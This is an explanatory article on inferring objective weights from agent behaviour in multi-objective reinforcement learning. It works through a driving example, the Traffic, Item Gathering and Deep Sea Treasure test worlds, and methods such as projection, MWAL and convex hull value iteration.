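# Testing preference inference in simulated driving and item-collection worlds with known objective weights

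## What is preference inference, and why test it where the answer is known?

Preference inference is the task of working out, from the behaviour of a person or program, how much weight that agent gives to each of several goals. Suppose a driver turns off the main road and cuts across a private yard. She arrives sooner, but she breaks a rule and runs a slightly higher risk of hitting something. An observer who already knows that time, rules and safety are at stake can try to infer from her route how much weight she gives to each. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to do well on several scores at once, have found a way to test such inferences. They replace the driver with a program, fix in advance the weights it gives to time, rules and collisions, and check whether a second program can recover those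 weights from a record of the first program's behaviour.

### Objectives, weights and utility

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of where each action leads from each state, and a numerical reward at every step. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines the multi-objective version by changing only the reward, which becomes a reward vector, a list of at least two numbers with one for each objective on which the agent is scored separately. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives a probability for each action. Its value is the list of expected total rewards, one for each objective, when the agent follows it.

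Two lists of totals often have no natural order. One policy saves time, another avoids collisions, and nothing in the process itself settles which is better. A weight vector does settle it. It has one number per objective, by convention positive and adding up to 1. Multiply each objective's total by its weight, add up the results, and the sum is the utility. For a recorded run with reward vectors $\mathbf{r}_0, \mathbf{r}_1, \dots$, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

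$$u = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_t$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the weight vector and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the driver has three routes. The scores are negative because all three objectives are penalties, and for now there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The last two columns give each route's utility under two different weight vectors, with the weights listed in the order time, rules, collisions.

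| Route | Time steps | Rule breaches | Expected collisions | Utility at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | Utility at (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | −6 | −2 | −0.10 | −0.88 | −1.26 |
| Side street | −9 | −1 | −0.05 | −1.04 | −1.23 |
| Main road | −10 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The short cut is best under the first set of weights and the main road is best under the second, even though time has the same weight in both.

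Discounting can change the choice too. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the two breaches come on the third and fourth steps of the short cut, and the risk of collision comes on the fourth. At weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) the short cut now has a utility of −0.68 and the main road −0.65, so the same driver stays on the main road. The four steps she would save come at the end of the journey, so discounting reduces them to the equivalent of 1.8 undiscounted steps, while the breaches come early and keep most of their effect on utility. Anyone who wants to infer weights from a route therefore has to know or guess the discount factor.

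A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. All three routes are on the front because each does better than each of the others on at least one objective.

A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains, for every weight vector, at least one policy with the highest utility. In this example, the short cut and the main road form such a set. The side street is slower than an even mixture of those two and no better on rules or collisions, so at least one of them outscores it whatever the weights. A driver who takes the side street must therefore have a reason that cannot be expressed as a weighted sum of these three objectives.

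### From behaviour back to weights

Preference inference uses known objectives and the scores from a recorded run to infer the unknown weight vector. This reverses planning, which starts with the weights and produces behaviour. Lu and colleagues also assume that the behaviour is optimal or close to it, and that only the weights account for the totals that the demonstrator (the agent under observation) can expect to collect.

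With those assumptions the short cut is informative, though not very. Without discounting, it beats the main road when

$$2\,w_{\text{time}} > w_{\text{rules}} + 0.05\,w_{\text{collisions}}$$

The inequality means that the driver would rather break one rule and accept a one-in-twenty chance of a collision than lose two time steps. This is a fact about her priorities, but a great many weight vectors satisfy the inequality. The same set-up extends to several people. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the experts share one list of features but each has their own weights, so they behave differently in the same surroundings.

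Preference inference is a narrow case of an older problem, inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines that problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as finding the reward function that best explains a set of recorded runs in a Markov decision process whose reward function is missing. That function need not be a weighted sum of familiar features, and Arora and Doshi list neural networks among the common forms. An observer facing this broader problem might not know that the driver considers rules at all, and might have to discover that she dislikes left turns.

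The distinction between the two is not sharp. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, which is mathematically the same setup as preference inference. But their algorithm looks for a policy that collects nearly the same total as the expert on every feature, because such a policy earns nearly the same utility whatever the true weights are. The algorithm can therefore succeed without finding those weights, and Abbeel and Ng state that it may never do so. Preference inference would fail in that case, because its goal is to find the weights.

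The word "preference" can also mislead. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) point out in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, the longer journal version of their earlier paper, that they use it to mean a set of weights on known objectives, while other researchers use it to mean a ranking of two pieces of behaviour. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the ranking sense and reverses the problem, giving the program a weight vector with each ranking and requiring it to learn the rewards.

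### Why not ask for the weights?

One reason to infer a driver's weights instead of asking for them is that the driver may not know them. Both papers by Lu, Mannion and Mason argue this using the example of a portfolio manager who picks stocks by balancing risk against possible profit. The manager may know that profit should count for more, but not whether its weight should be 0.7, 0.8 or something else. People can't get the number from ordinary experience, so they find one by trial and error. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down weights for following distance, speed, lane changes and other factors that would add up to driving well. They noted that people teach young adults to drive by showing them how, rather than by reciting a reward function.

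In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) draw on decision analysis to explain that choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing among real alternatives. Weights are also technically hard to set because the relation between weights and results can be far from proportional. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants a power system to double its average output. Doubling the weight on output will not reliably achieve this.

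Lu and colleagues also warn that a small error in a stated weight can produce a very different policy. How precise the stated weight has to be depends on how near the true weight is to a point where the best policy changes. For example, when the driver's weight on time is 0.1 and rules and collisions share the rest, she takes the short cut if her true weight on rules is 0.15. If she reports 0.18, a program acting for her stays on the main road, but if she reports 0.02, a much larger error, the program takes the short cut as she does. She has no way of knowing how near her true weight is to such a point.

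Inference may not be the right remedy. Roijers and colleagues prefer to compute a set of policies that covers all the plausible weights, show the user what each one achieves, and let the user choose. That approach is hard to improve on when someone is present to choose and the options are few. Inference is useful when the person is absent, or when the only evidence available is a record of past behaviour.

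Evidence about weights can take several forms.

- A demonstration is a recorded run, such as the driver's route. The method in *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) searches for the weights under which a policy would most probably have taken the recorded actions.
- A comparison is a verdict on two runs or two policies. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) models it as a choice of the one with the higher weighted value.
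- A correction is an intervention during a run, as when a passenger grabs the wheel, and a learner can treat the altered course as better than the one it replaced.
- Language is an instruction in words, such as a request to hurry but stay off the pavement; *Promptable Behaviors* covers this form too.

In a less familiar case, the learner receives only one overall score for each step and has to find the weights used to compute it, as in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019).

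The main choice is between inferring preferences from demonstrations and inferring them from comparisons. Inference from demonstrations normally assumes an expert who acts optimally, and *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) objects that people are known not to act optimally. Comparisons are easier for the person, who only has to recognise the better of two runs. But someone has to answer the questions, and Lu and colleagues consider this a disadvantage, since their own method needs only a recording.

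### The test with known weights

A test of any such learner goes through five steps. Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment is an early example that follows most of them.

1. The experimenter chooses a weight vector, the ground-truth weights. Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square blocks and made presence in each block a separate feature. Each block had a nine-in-ten chance of a weight of zero and otherwise got a random weight between 0 and 1, after which they rescaled the weights to add up to 1.
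2. The experimenter computes or trains a demonstrator that does as well as possible under those weights. The demonstrator on the grid followed an optimal policy, although each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending it in a random direction.
3. The demonstrator acts and the experimenter records it. Abbeel and Ng varied the number of recorded runs to see how many the learner needed.
4. The learner receives the recording and the list of objectives, but not the weights, and produces an estimate.
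5. The experimenter compares the estimate with the ground-truth weights.

At the last step in this list, Abbeel and Ng compared the learner's performance with the expert's, in keeping with their aim, instead of scoring the weights themselves. Lu and colleagues, who used several environments including a small grid world called Traffic, measured the distance between the inferred and true weights. They then measured the difference in utility between an agent acting on the inferred weights and one acting on the true weights.

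The two measures can disagree. Suppose a driver's weights are 0.1 on time, 0.02 on rules and 0.88 on collisions, and a learner returns 0.1, 0.15 and 0.75. The estimate is poor, since it gives rules more than seven times their true weight, but acting on it leaves the driver no worse off because the short cut is still her best route. Arora and Doshi regard this kind of disagreement as a reason not to compare reward functions directly. They also distrust counting the states in which two policies agree, since a single wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They recommend measuring the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, with both evaluated under the true reward function. This is sound if the learned policy will be used in the same world, but too lenient if somebody wants to know what the driver cares about or to predict what she will do where the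 options are different.

Either way the experimenter needs the true weights, which is why Arora and Doshi confine their measure to the development stage of a method. Recordings of people don't include these weights. For example, one data set Arora and Doshi mention contains the paths of real cars on motorway entry ramps, from which a learner might estimate how typical drivers trade speed against safety. The first four steps can be adapted to this data, but the fifth can't, because the drivers' true weights are unknown. Asking the drivers for their weights would bring back the difficulty that made inference attractive.

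In a simulation the true weights are known, but the experimenter also builds the demonstrator, normally to maximise a weighted sum of the same objectives that the learner has on its list. In the 2023 experiments of Lu and colleagues, trained agents produced all the demonstrations, some with one or two superfluous steps added to imitate an imperfect performer. Lu and colleagues left real human demonstrations to future work. Passing such a test shows that a learner can infer the weights when its assumptions hold, and a learner that fails is unlikely to succeed with people.

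With people, the nearest substitute for the fifth step is to estimate the weights from some of a driver's journeys and check whether they predict the others. This is a weaker check because wrong weights can still predict correctly. For example, a driver with a weight of 0.02 on rules and a driver with a weight of 0.15 will both cut across the yard every morning, so observing more mornings won't distinguish them. A second yard would distinguish them if crossing it broke the same rules and carried the same risk but saved two time steps instead of four, because the first driver would still cross and the second would keep to the road.

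## How do the Traffic and Item Gathering worlds work?

Two of the three worlds in which Lu and colleagues tested their learner, Traffic and Item Gathering, come from Källström and Heintz (2019), *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which aimed to improve the computer-controlled characters in simulators that train people. Experts have usually written the behaviour of such characters by hand, which is slow and expensive. Characters can instead learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, but they then normally behave the same way in every session, whereas an instructor may want an easy opponent for a beginner and a hard one for an advanced student. Källström and Heintz therefore trained a single agent whose priorities an instructor could change while the simulation was running. They built the two grid worlds to show that changing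 the priorities changed the agent's behaviour.

The same design suits preference inference because an agent that takes its weights as an input can produce a demonstration for any weight vector the experimenter picks. DWPI, Lu and colleagues' inference method, learns from such demonstrations. Källström and Heintz had already identified eliciting users' preferences as future work.

### An agent that takes its weights as an input

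Both worlds are grids of 8 by 8 cells. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is, and its moves always succeed. Parts of the surroundings change randomly from one episode (a single run from start to finish) to the next. The agent receives the current grid as a colour image, along with the images from the previous two steps. A single image would show where a car is but not which way it is moving.

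After every step, the world returns an event vector, a list of zeros and ones that records which scored events just happened. In Traffic, the four entries mark a time step, a collected item, a step on the road and a collision. An agent that steps on the road without collecting anything or hitting a car gets (1, 0, 1, 0). The agent's reward is the weighted sum of these entries, so this step earns −21 with weights of (−1, 50, −20, −50) and −5 with weights of (−5, 50, 0, −50). Källström and Heintz put the minus signs in the weights rather than the scores, which doesn't change the products.

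The agent chooses its actions with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the discounted total reward that will follow each possible action. Two layers process the images, and two more take their output together with the weight vector and produce five estimates, one per action.

1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a weight vector at random from a permitted range and keeps it until the episode ends.
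2. At each time step it feeds the images and the weights into the network and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Now and then it takes a random action to explore.
3. It turns the resulting events into one reward and stores the experience in a memory, along with the weights that were in force.
4. From time to time it draws 32 stored experiences and adjusts the network.

The adjustment moves the estimate $Q(s,a,\mathbf{w})$, for action $a$ in situation $s$ with weights $\mathbf{w}$, towards

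$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',\mathbf{w})$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the situation that followed and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Because the weights are part of the input, the same images can lead to different actions under different weights. Källström and Heintz trained this agent for 20 million steps and repeated the experiments with five random seeds. For comparison they also trained agents that each had one unchanging weight vector, for 10 million steps.

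O’Callaghan and Mannion (2021), in *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, rebuilt the agent for a game in which two predators hunt one prey. They had to find the layer sizes and input scaling by experiment because the 2019 paper left them out. They trained the predators on only five weight settings, ranging from full priority on catching the prey alone to full priority on catching it as a team. At settings between these five, the share of team captures still rose with the weight on teamwork. This is encouraging for preference inference, since no demonstrator can be trained on every possible weight vector. But they also found, as Källström and Heintz had, that an agent with adjustable weights performs slightly worse than one trained for a single set of weights.

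### Traffic

In Traffic, two green items lie in the upper corners of the grid. Cars drive up and down a road in the centre, turning round whenever they meet a wall or the edge of the grid. Each car's starting position, direction and speed vary randomly between episodes. The agent starts in the lower left corner and has to collect both items. The rules forbid it to step on the road, but it is able to do so. An episode ends when the agent has both items or after 50 steps. A collision incurs a penalty but doesn't end the episode.

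Källström and Heintz let the weights vary within fixed limits and chose four profiles for closer study.

| | Time step | Item | Step on road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | −10 to −1 | +50 | −20 to 0 | −50 to 0 |
| Always Safe | −1 | +50 | −20 | −50 |
| Always Fast | −10 | +50 | −10 | −10 |
| Fast and Safe | −5 | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| Slow and Safe | −1 | +50 | 0 | −50 |

The item weight is +50 in every profile, so the other three weights can be compared against it. A separate penalty for walking into a wall or off the grid is also the same in every profile. In Always Fast, Källström and Heintz gave a step on the road the same penalty as a collision so that the agent might deliberately walk into a car to avoid a long detour.

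The weights determine which route is better. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that crossing the road takes 8 fewer time steps than going round, but adds 2 steps on the road and 0.3 expected collisions. Both routes collect both items, so the item weight does not affect the choice.

| Profile | Gain from crossing | Cost of crossing | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 8 × 1 = 8 | 2 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 55 | Round |
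| Always Fast | 8 × 10 = 80 | 2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 23 | Across |
| Fast and Safe | 8 × 5 = 40 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | Across |
| Slow and Safe | 8 × 1 = 8 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | Round |

With the Slow and Safe weights, crossing is worthwhile when the expected number of collisions is below 8/50, or 0.16. The agent can see the cars, so it should cross when the road is quiet and go round when it is busy. The limit for Fast and Safe is 0.8, so an agent with those weights should cross in nearly any traffic. An agent with the Always Safe weights should never cross, because even on an empty road the two forbidden steps would incur a penalty of 40 and save only 8.

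Källström and Heintz then ran the trained agent for 10,000 episodes with each profile and recorded these averages.

| Profile | Time steps | Items | Steps on road | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 28.6 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Always Fast | 14.2 | 2.00 | 6.07 | 2.14 |
| Fast and Safe | 20.9 | 2.00 | 6.65 | 0.44 |
| Slow and Safe | 25.3 | 1.99 | 5.80 | 0.26 |

The real short cut is larger than the illustrative one. The agent needs at least 14 steps, 7 to reach the upper left corner and 7 more to reach the upper right one. With the Always Fast weights, it comes very close to that minimum, spending about six steps on the road and hitting a car twice in a typical episode. With the Always Safe weights, it takes twice as long, which is about the time needed to fetch the first item, go back down, walk along the bottom row and climb the other side.

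With the Fast and Safe weights, the agent usually crosses through the middle of the road and dodges the cars, which adds almost seven steps to the minimum but avoids four-fifths of the collisions. With the Slow and Safe weights, its behaviour varies much more between episodes. The number of time steps has a standard deviation of 6.5, compared with 0.6 for Always Fast, as one would expect of an agent that adapts its route to the traffic.

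Because the weights are known, we can check whether the agent did as well as it could with each profile. Scoring each of the four average records with each of the four weight vectors, without discounting, gives the following utilities.

| Weights | Always Safe record | Always Fast record | Fast and Safe record | Slow and Safe record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 71 | −143 | −76 | −55 |
| Always Fast | −186 | −124 | −180 | −214 |
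| Fast and Safe | −43 | −78 | −27 | −40 |
| Slow and Safe | 71 | −21 | 57 | 61 |

With the first three weight vectors, the agent's own record scores best. The Always Fast totals are all negative, even though collecting two items adds 100. The agent still collects them because it would otherwise incur the time penalty for all 50 steps. With the Slow and Safe weights, however, the agent scored 61 but would have scored about 71 by going round the road every time. On average it saved 3.3 time steps but had 0.26 collisions, and with these weights a collision counts for as much as 50 time steps. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

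An observer who assumed the Slow and Safe record was optimal would infer that the agent preferred it to the long way round, and therefore that the agent considers a collision less bad than 13 time steps. Under the agent's true objective, a collision is as bad as 50 time steps.

The shortfall seems to come from training. After 10 million training steps, the same adjustable agent spent 1.92 steps per episode on the road with these weights and scored 65, so further training made it worse on this profile. An agent trained on the Slow and Safe weights alone scored 70. But the agent trained only on Always Fast did poorly too. It often took the long way round, needed 28.7 steps on average and collected 1.80 items instead of 2. Källström and Heintz concluded that it was stuck in a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve, although a very different one would do better. An experimenter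 can therefore know the ground-truth weights exactly and still have a demonstrator that follows them poorly.

Lu and colleagues trained their own agents, which may have had other faults. The calculation applies only to the agent of 2019.

### Item Gathering

Item Gathering adds a second agent, which raises the question of how much the first agent cares about the other's success. Three green, three red and two yellow items appear at random among the 16 cells in the centre of the grid. The second agent follows a fixed program and tries to collect the red ones. An episode ends after 30 steps, or earlier if neither agent wants any of the remaining items.

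The four adjustable weights apply to green items, red items, yellow items and items that the other agent collects. Each can range from −20 to +20, so an instructor can make the agent avoid a colour. Time steps and attempts to leave the grid carry fixed penalties.

The weight on the other agent's items changes how much the first agent gains by taking a red item. The first agent earns its weight on red if it takes the item, or its weight on the other agent's items if the other agent picks it up instead. The gain from taking the item is the first weight minus the second, ignoring any time spent fetching it. The table shows this difference alongside the behaviour that Källström and Heintz measured, again over 10,000 episodes per profile.

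| Profile | Weights (green, red, yellow, other agent) | Gain from taking a red item | Time steps | Green | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 10, 20, 10, −20 | 40 | 17.5 | 2.89 | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| Cooperative | 10, 20, 10, 20 | 0 | 13.6 | 2.99 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Fair | 20, 15, 20, 20 | −5 | 13.7 | 2.99 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| Generous | 20, 0, 20, 20 | −20 | 13.8 | 2.99 | 0.06 | 1.99 |

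The number of red items falls as the gain falls. With the Competitive weights, the agent chases its rival for the red items, but the rival still gets slightly more of them. The chase takes time, so the agent sometimes fails to collect all the green and yellow items before the episode ends.

Lu and colleagues say that both agents prioritize red items in the "Cooperative" profile. The weight on red is high, but the first agent earns 20 for a red item whoever collects it, so it has no reason to make a special effort to collect one itself. In the measurements, it collected fewer than one of the three red items on average.

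Fair and Generous are hard to tell apart. Their weights on red are 15 and 0, a large difference on a scale that ends at 20, but under both profiles it is best to leave red items for the other agent unless waiting takes too long. The agents that Källström and Heintz trained for one profile at a time did this, taking 0.04 red items per episode with the Fair weights and 0.02 with the Generous ones. The adjustable agent took 0.20 and 0.06, so much of the difference between its two profiles may come from imperfect training. A learner trained on this agent could use that difference to separate the profiles, but might then fail with a more skilful demonstrator.

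A single episode would not help much either, because an agent that averages 0.20 red items per episode must have taken none in at least 80% of its episodes, and one that averages 0.06 must have taken none in at least 94%. Lu and colleagues average the totals of 100 demonstrations before passing them to the learner.

### How the later versions differ

Lu and colleagues kept the eight profiles but changed how they are written, and in one case what they contain. They turned penalties into events worth −1 so that the weights on them could be positive. They also made the penalty for hitting a wall an objective with its own weight, and did the same with the time penalty in Item Gathering. Traffic now has five weights and Item Gathering has six.

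The 2024 paper lists the weights on their original scale, while the 2023 paper lists them rescaled to add up to 1. The learner works with rescaled weights in both papers. The two lists for Traffic follow, in the order time, item, road, collision, wall.

| Profile | 2024 list | 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1, 50, 10, 50, 1 | 0.01, 0.45, 0.09, 0.44, 0.01 |
| Always Fast | 10, 50, 10, 10, 1 | 0.12, 0.62, 0.12, 0.13, 0.01 |
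| Fast and Safe | 5, 50, 0, 50, 1 | 0.05, 0.47, 0.00, 0.47, 0.01 |
| Slow and Safe | 1, 50, 0, 50, 1 | 0.01, 0.49, 0.00, 0.49, 0.01 |

Dividing all the weights in a profile by the same number does not affect any choice, because gains and losses shrink together. The item weight was 50 in every profile but ranges from 0.45 to 0.62 after rescaling, because the other weights add up to different totals. Rounding to two decimals also slightly changes the ratios between weights. In Always Safe, a collision was worth 50 time steps and is now worth 44.

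Lu and colleagues reduced the road penalty in Always Safe from the 20 used by Källström and Heintz to 10. Only the 2024 paper shows the 10 directly, but the 2023 figure of 0.09 implies it too, since a penalty of 20 would have given about 0.16. In the illustrative calculation, the total penalty for crossing falls from 55 to 35. This is still far above the gain of 8, so the agent should go round the road either way, but the learner has to recover a different weight.

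In Item Gathering, the Competitive profile has a negative weight on the other agent's success, which doesn't fit a set of positive weights that add up to 1. In 2023, Lu and colleagues removed the minus sign and stored it in a separate "Cooperative Flag", set to 0 or 1. Competitive and Cooperative then have the same six weights (0.02 for time, 0.08 for wall, 0.15 for green, 0.30 for red, 0.15 for yellow and 0.30 for the other agent) and differ only in the flag. The flag is not part of the vector to be inferred, so that vector is the same for both profiles. Lu and colleagues put the negative weight back in 2024.

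The 2023 paper also gives two different sets of true weights for some profiles. The Generous weight on red is 0.00 in the description of the experiment but 0.11 in the table of results. The Fair weight on red is 0.19 in one place and 0.16 in the other. Lu and colleagues mention that they fine-tuned the original weights to avoid negative values, which may explain the differences. An agent with the 0.11 weight should still leave red items alone, since its weight on the other agent's success is 0.26. However, the error of an estimate depends on which weights are taken as true.

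*MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) is a set of test worlds for several agents with several objectives. Its *All Environments* page lists an Item Gathering world adapted from the 2019 one. According to the documentation page *moitem gathering*, this version keeps the 8 by 8 grid and the two agents, but its reward vector has entries only for the three kinds of item. It has none for time or the other agent's success, so the Competitive profile has no direct equivalent. By default, the layout is the same in every episode and the limit is 10 steps, fewer than the 2019 agent needed on average with any of its four profiles. Results from the two versions are not comparable without changes to these settings.

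### Convex Deep Sea Treasure

Nobody has mapped the Pareto front of Traffic or Item Gathering, so the exact weights at which the best policy changes are unknown. Lu and colleagues added a third world where these weights are known.

Deep Sea Treasure is an old test problem with two objectives, time and treasure. A submarine starts in the upper left corner of a grid and moves one cell at a time, losing one point per step. There are ten treasures, and those further away are worth more. The episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original treasure values as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124.

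Those values make the original a poor test of preference inference. According to *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), its convex coverage set has only two policies. These must be the trips to the nearest and the richest treasure, because the nearest is best when only time counts and the richest is best when only treasure counts. No weighted sum makes any of the other eight treasures the best choice.

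Convex versions change the values so that every treasure is best for some weights. Lu and colleagues use the version from *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017). The two weights add up to 1, so the weight on treasure alone describes a preference. Lu and colleagues give the range of treasure weights that makes each treasure the best destination, in steps of 0.01.

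| Treasure, nearest first | Weight on treasure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00–0.05 |
| 2 | 0.06–0.07 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.09 |
| 4 | 0.10–0.11 |
| 5 | 0.12–0.14 |
| 6 | 0.15–0.16 |
| 7 | 0.17–0.20 |
| 8 | 0.21–0.33 |
| 9 | 0.34–0.50 |
| 10 | 0.51–1.00 |

Each boundary is the weight at which the extra treasure exactly pays for the extra time. If the next treasure is worth $\Delta v$ more and lies $\Delta t$ steps further away, then without discounting the boundary is where

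$$w\,\Delta v=(1-w)\,\Delta t$$

The last two treasures are worth 122 and 124. Since the boundary between them is at about 0.5, the more valuable one must be about two steps further away.

Different papers use different maps under the same name. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient* gives a convex version with treasures worth between 0.7 and 23.7, and *Dynamic Weights* uses a map on which each treasure is best for about 10% of the weights. On the map that Lu and colleagues used, some treasures are best for a much larger share of the weights than others. An estimate of 0.55 therefore counts as correct when the true weight is 0.95, but an estimate of 0.05 counts as wrong when the true weight is 0.06.

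## How does a learner work back from behaviour to weights?

Suppose a recording shows the driver from the earlier example taking the short cut, with 6 time steps, 2 rule breaches and 0.1 expected collisions. Her true weights are 0.1 on time, 0.1 on rules and 0.8 on collisions. The learner has the recording, the list of objectives and a simulator, but not the weights. Several methods can estimate the weights, but they give very different answers from this one recording.

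### Guess, compare and correct

The most direct way is to guess a weight vector, find out how an agent with those weights behaves, and change the guess if the behaviour doesn't match. Ikenaga and Arai (2024), in *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, estimate weights from a sequence of decisions and use the estimates to rank Pareto-optimal policies from the decision-maker's point of view. Lu and colleagues rebuilt a 2018 method by the same two researchers, the projection method, as a baseline for their own. In their description it works like this:

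1. Pick a weight vector at random.
2. Train a reinforcement learning agent on those weights.
3. Run the agent and average its total on each objective.
4. Compare these totals with the demonstrator's. If the gap has closed, or has stopped shrinking, return the current weights.
5. Otherwise pick another weight vector and go back to step 2.

Lu and colleagues describe step 5 as random sampling, but Abbeel and Ng's original algorithm uses the projection that gives the method its name. It sets the next weight vector to the demonstrator's totals minus the nearest mixture of totals that the learner's own agents have reached so far. If the first agent takes the main road, with totals of (−10, 0, 0), the subtraction gives weights of (4, −2, −0.1). An agent with these weights takes the short cut, so the algorithm stops, even though the two negative weights reward breaking rules and hitting things.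 This didn't matter to Abbeel and Ng, who only wanted to reproduce the behaviour. A baseline that samples at random among positive weights avoids such answers but loses the projection's guidance.

Multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning (MWAL), which Lu and colleagues credit to Takayama and Arai, keeps the loop and replaces step 5 with a formula:

$$w_n \leftarrow w_n\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2\log k}{N}}\right)^{-(\mu_n-\mu_{E,n})}$$

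Here $w_n$ is the weight on objective $n$, $k$ is the number of objectives, $N$ is the total number of rounds, and $\mu_n$ and $\mu_{E,n}$ are the agent's and the demonstrator's average totals on objective $n$. The weight on an objective grows when the demonstrator did better on it than the agent.

Suppose the current guess is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which sends the agent down the main road. With three objectives and 100 rounds, the number in the large brackets is 1.148.

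| | Time | Rules | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weight | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Agent's total | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstrator's total | −6 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Exponent | 4 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Multiply weight by | 1.738 | 0.758 | 0.986 |
| New weight | 0.174 | 0.228 | 0.592 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.175 | 0.229 | 0.596 |

An agent with the new weights takes the short cut, so the search ends after one update. The weights it returns depend on where it began. An agent with equal weights on all three objectives also takes the short cut, so a search that started from equal weights would have returned them unchanged.

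The formula has two weaknesses that matter in the grid worlds. Multiplying a weight by a positive number can't change its sign, so a search that starts from positive weights will never reach the −20 in the Competitive profile of Item Gathering. The formula also uses raw totals, so the weights on objectives with large totals change fastest. With five objectives and 100 rounds, an agent that is 14 steps slower than the demonstrator in Traffic has its time weight multiplied by ten in a single update, while a gap of two collisions changes the collision weight by a factor of only 1.4. This may be why the MWAL baseline of 2023 often put nearly all the weight on time.

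Imperfect demonstrations cause another problem. Suppose the driver dawdles and takes 7 steps on the short cut instead of 6. No weights make an agent dawdle, so its totals never match hers. With the weights in the last row of the table, the agent finishes one step sooner than she does, so each update shrinks the weight on time. After three updates the agent switches to the main road, where it takes three steps more than she does, and the next update sends it back to the short cut.

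Both methods need a lot of computation because the learner can't calculate an agent's totals directly from its weights. It first has to find the best behaviour for those weights, which means solving the whole planning problem. Källström and Heintz used 10 million training steps for each agent with fixed weights, so 50 guesses at that rate would take 500 million, and a new demonstrator would require a new search. An agent that takes its weights as an input could avoid most of this computation, since it can act on any guess without more training. Lu and colleagues used the same kinds of agent in the baselines as in their own method, but they report that the baselines still had to repeat the full training for every new demonstration. Part of their method's speed advantage therefore comes from reusing an agent, which a search could also do.

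### Keep every weight vector that fits

Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan introduced in 2008, does the planning for all weights in a single run. For every action in every situation, it stores the lists of totals that the agent could go on to collect and that are best for some weight vector. Inferring weights is a secondary use of the method. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the learner uses the stored totals to find the weights consistent with each of the demonstrator's actions, then keeps the weights consistent with all of them.

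Because there are only three routes, the learner can use the driver's choice of route instead of her individual actions. As before, taking the short cut instead of the main road implies that $2\,w_{\text{time}} \ge w_{\text{rules}} + 0.05\,w_{\text{collisions}}$. If every possible weight vector counts equally, 65% of them satisfy this condition. Suppose the learner then sees the driver keep to the road at the second yard, where crossing saves only two time steps. This implies that $w_{\text{time}} \le w_{\text{rules}} + 0.05\,w_{\text{collisions}}$. Only 17% of the weight vectors satisfy both conditions. They include the driver's true weights, but also equal weights and the (0.175, 0.229, 0.596) from the multiplicative update.

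The result is a set of weight vectors, whereas the search methods return a single one. A set shows more accurately what can be learned from the recording, because readers can see that the weight on collisions is still almost unknown. It is harder to use when a program has to act on one weight vector, because someone has to choose that vector by a rule that doesn't come from the recording.

This approach also depends on the demonstrator never making a mistake. If the driver takes the short cut on Monday and the main road on Tuesday, the only weight vectors left are those that make the two routes equally good. If she takes the side street, none are left. The stored lists are another limitation. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* argues that methods that explicitly keep sets of policies are hard to scale to many objectives.

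### Search with scores instead of demonstrations

Yang and colleagues train one network for all weight vectors and then use it to find hidden weights. For each action, the network estimates a separate total for every objective. Each training update for one weight vector also compares the totals learned under other weight vectors and uses whichever gives the highest utility. Good behaviour found under one set of weights can then improve the agent's behaviour under another.

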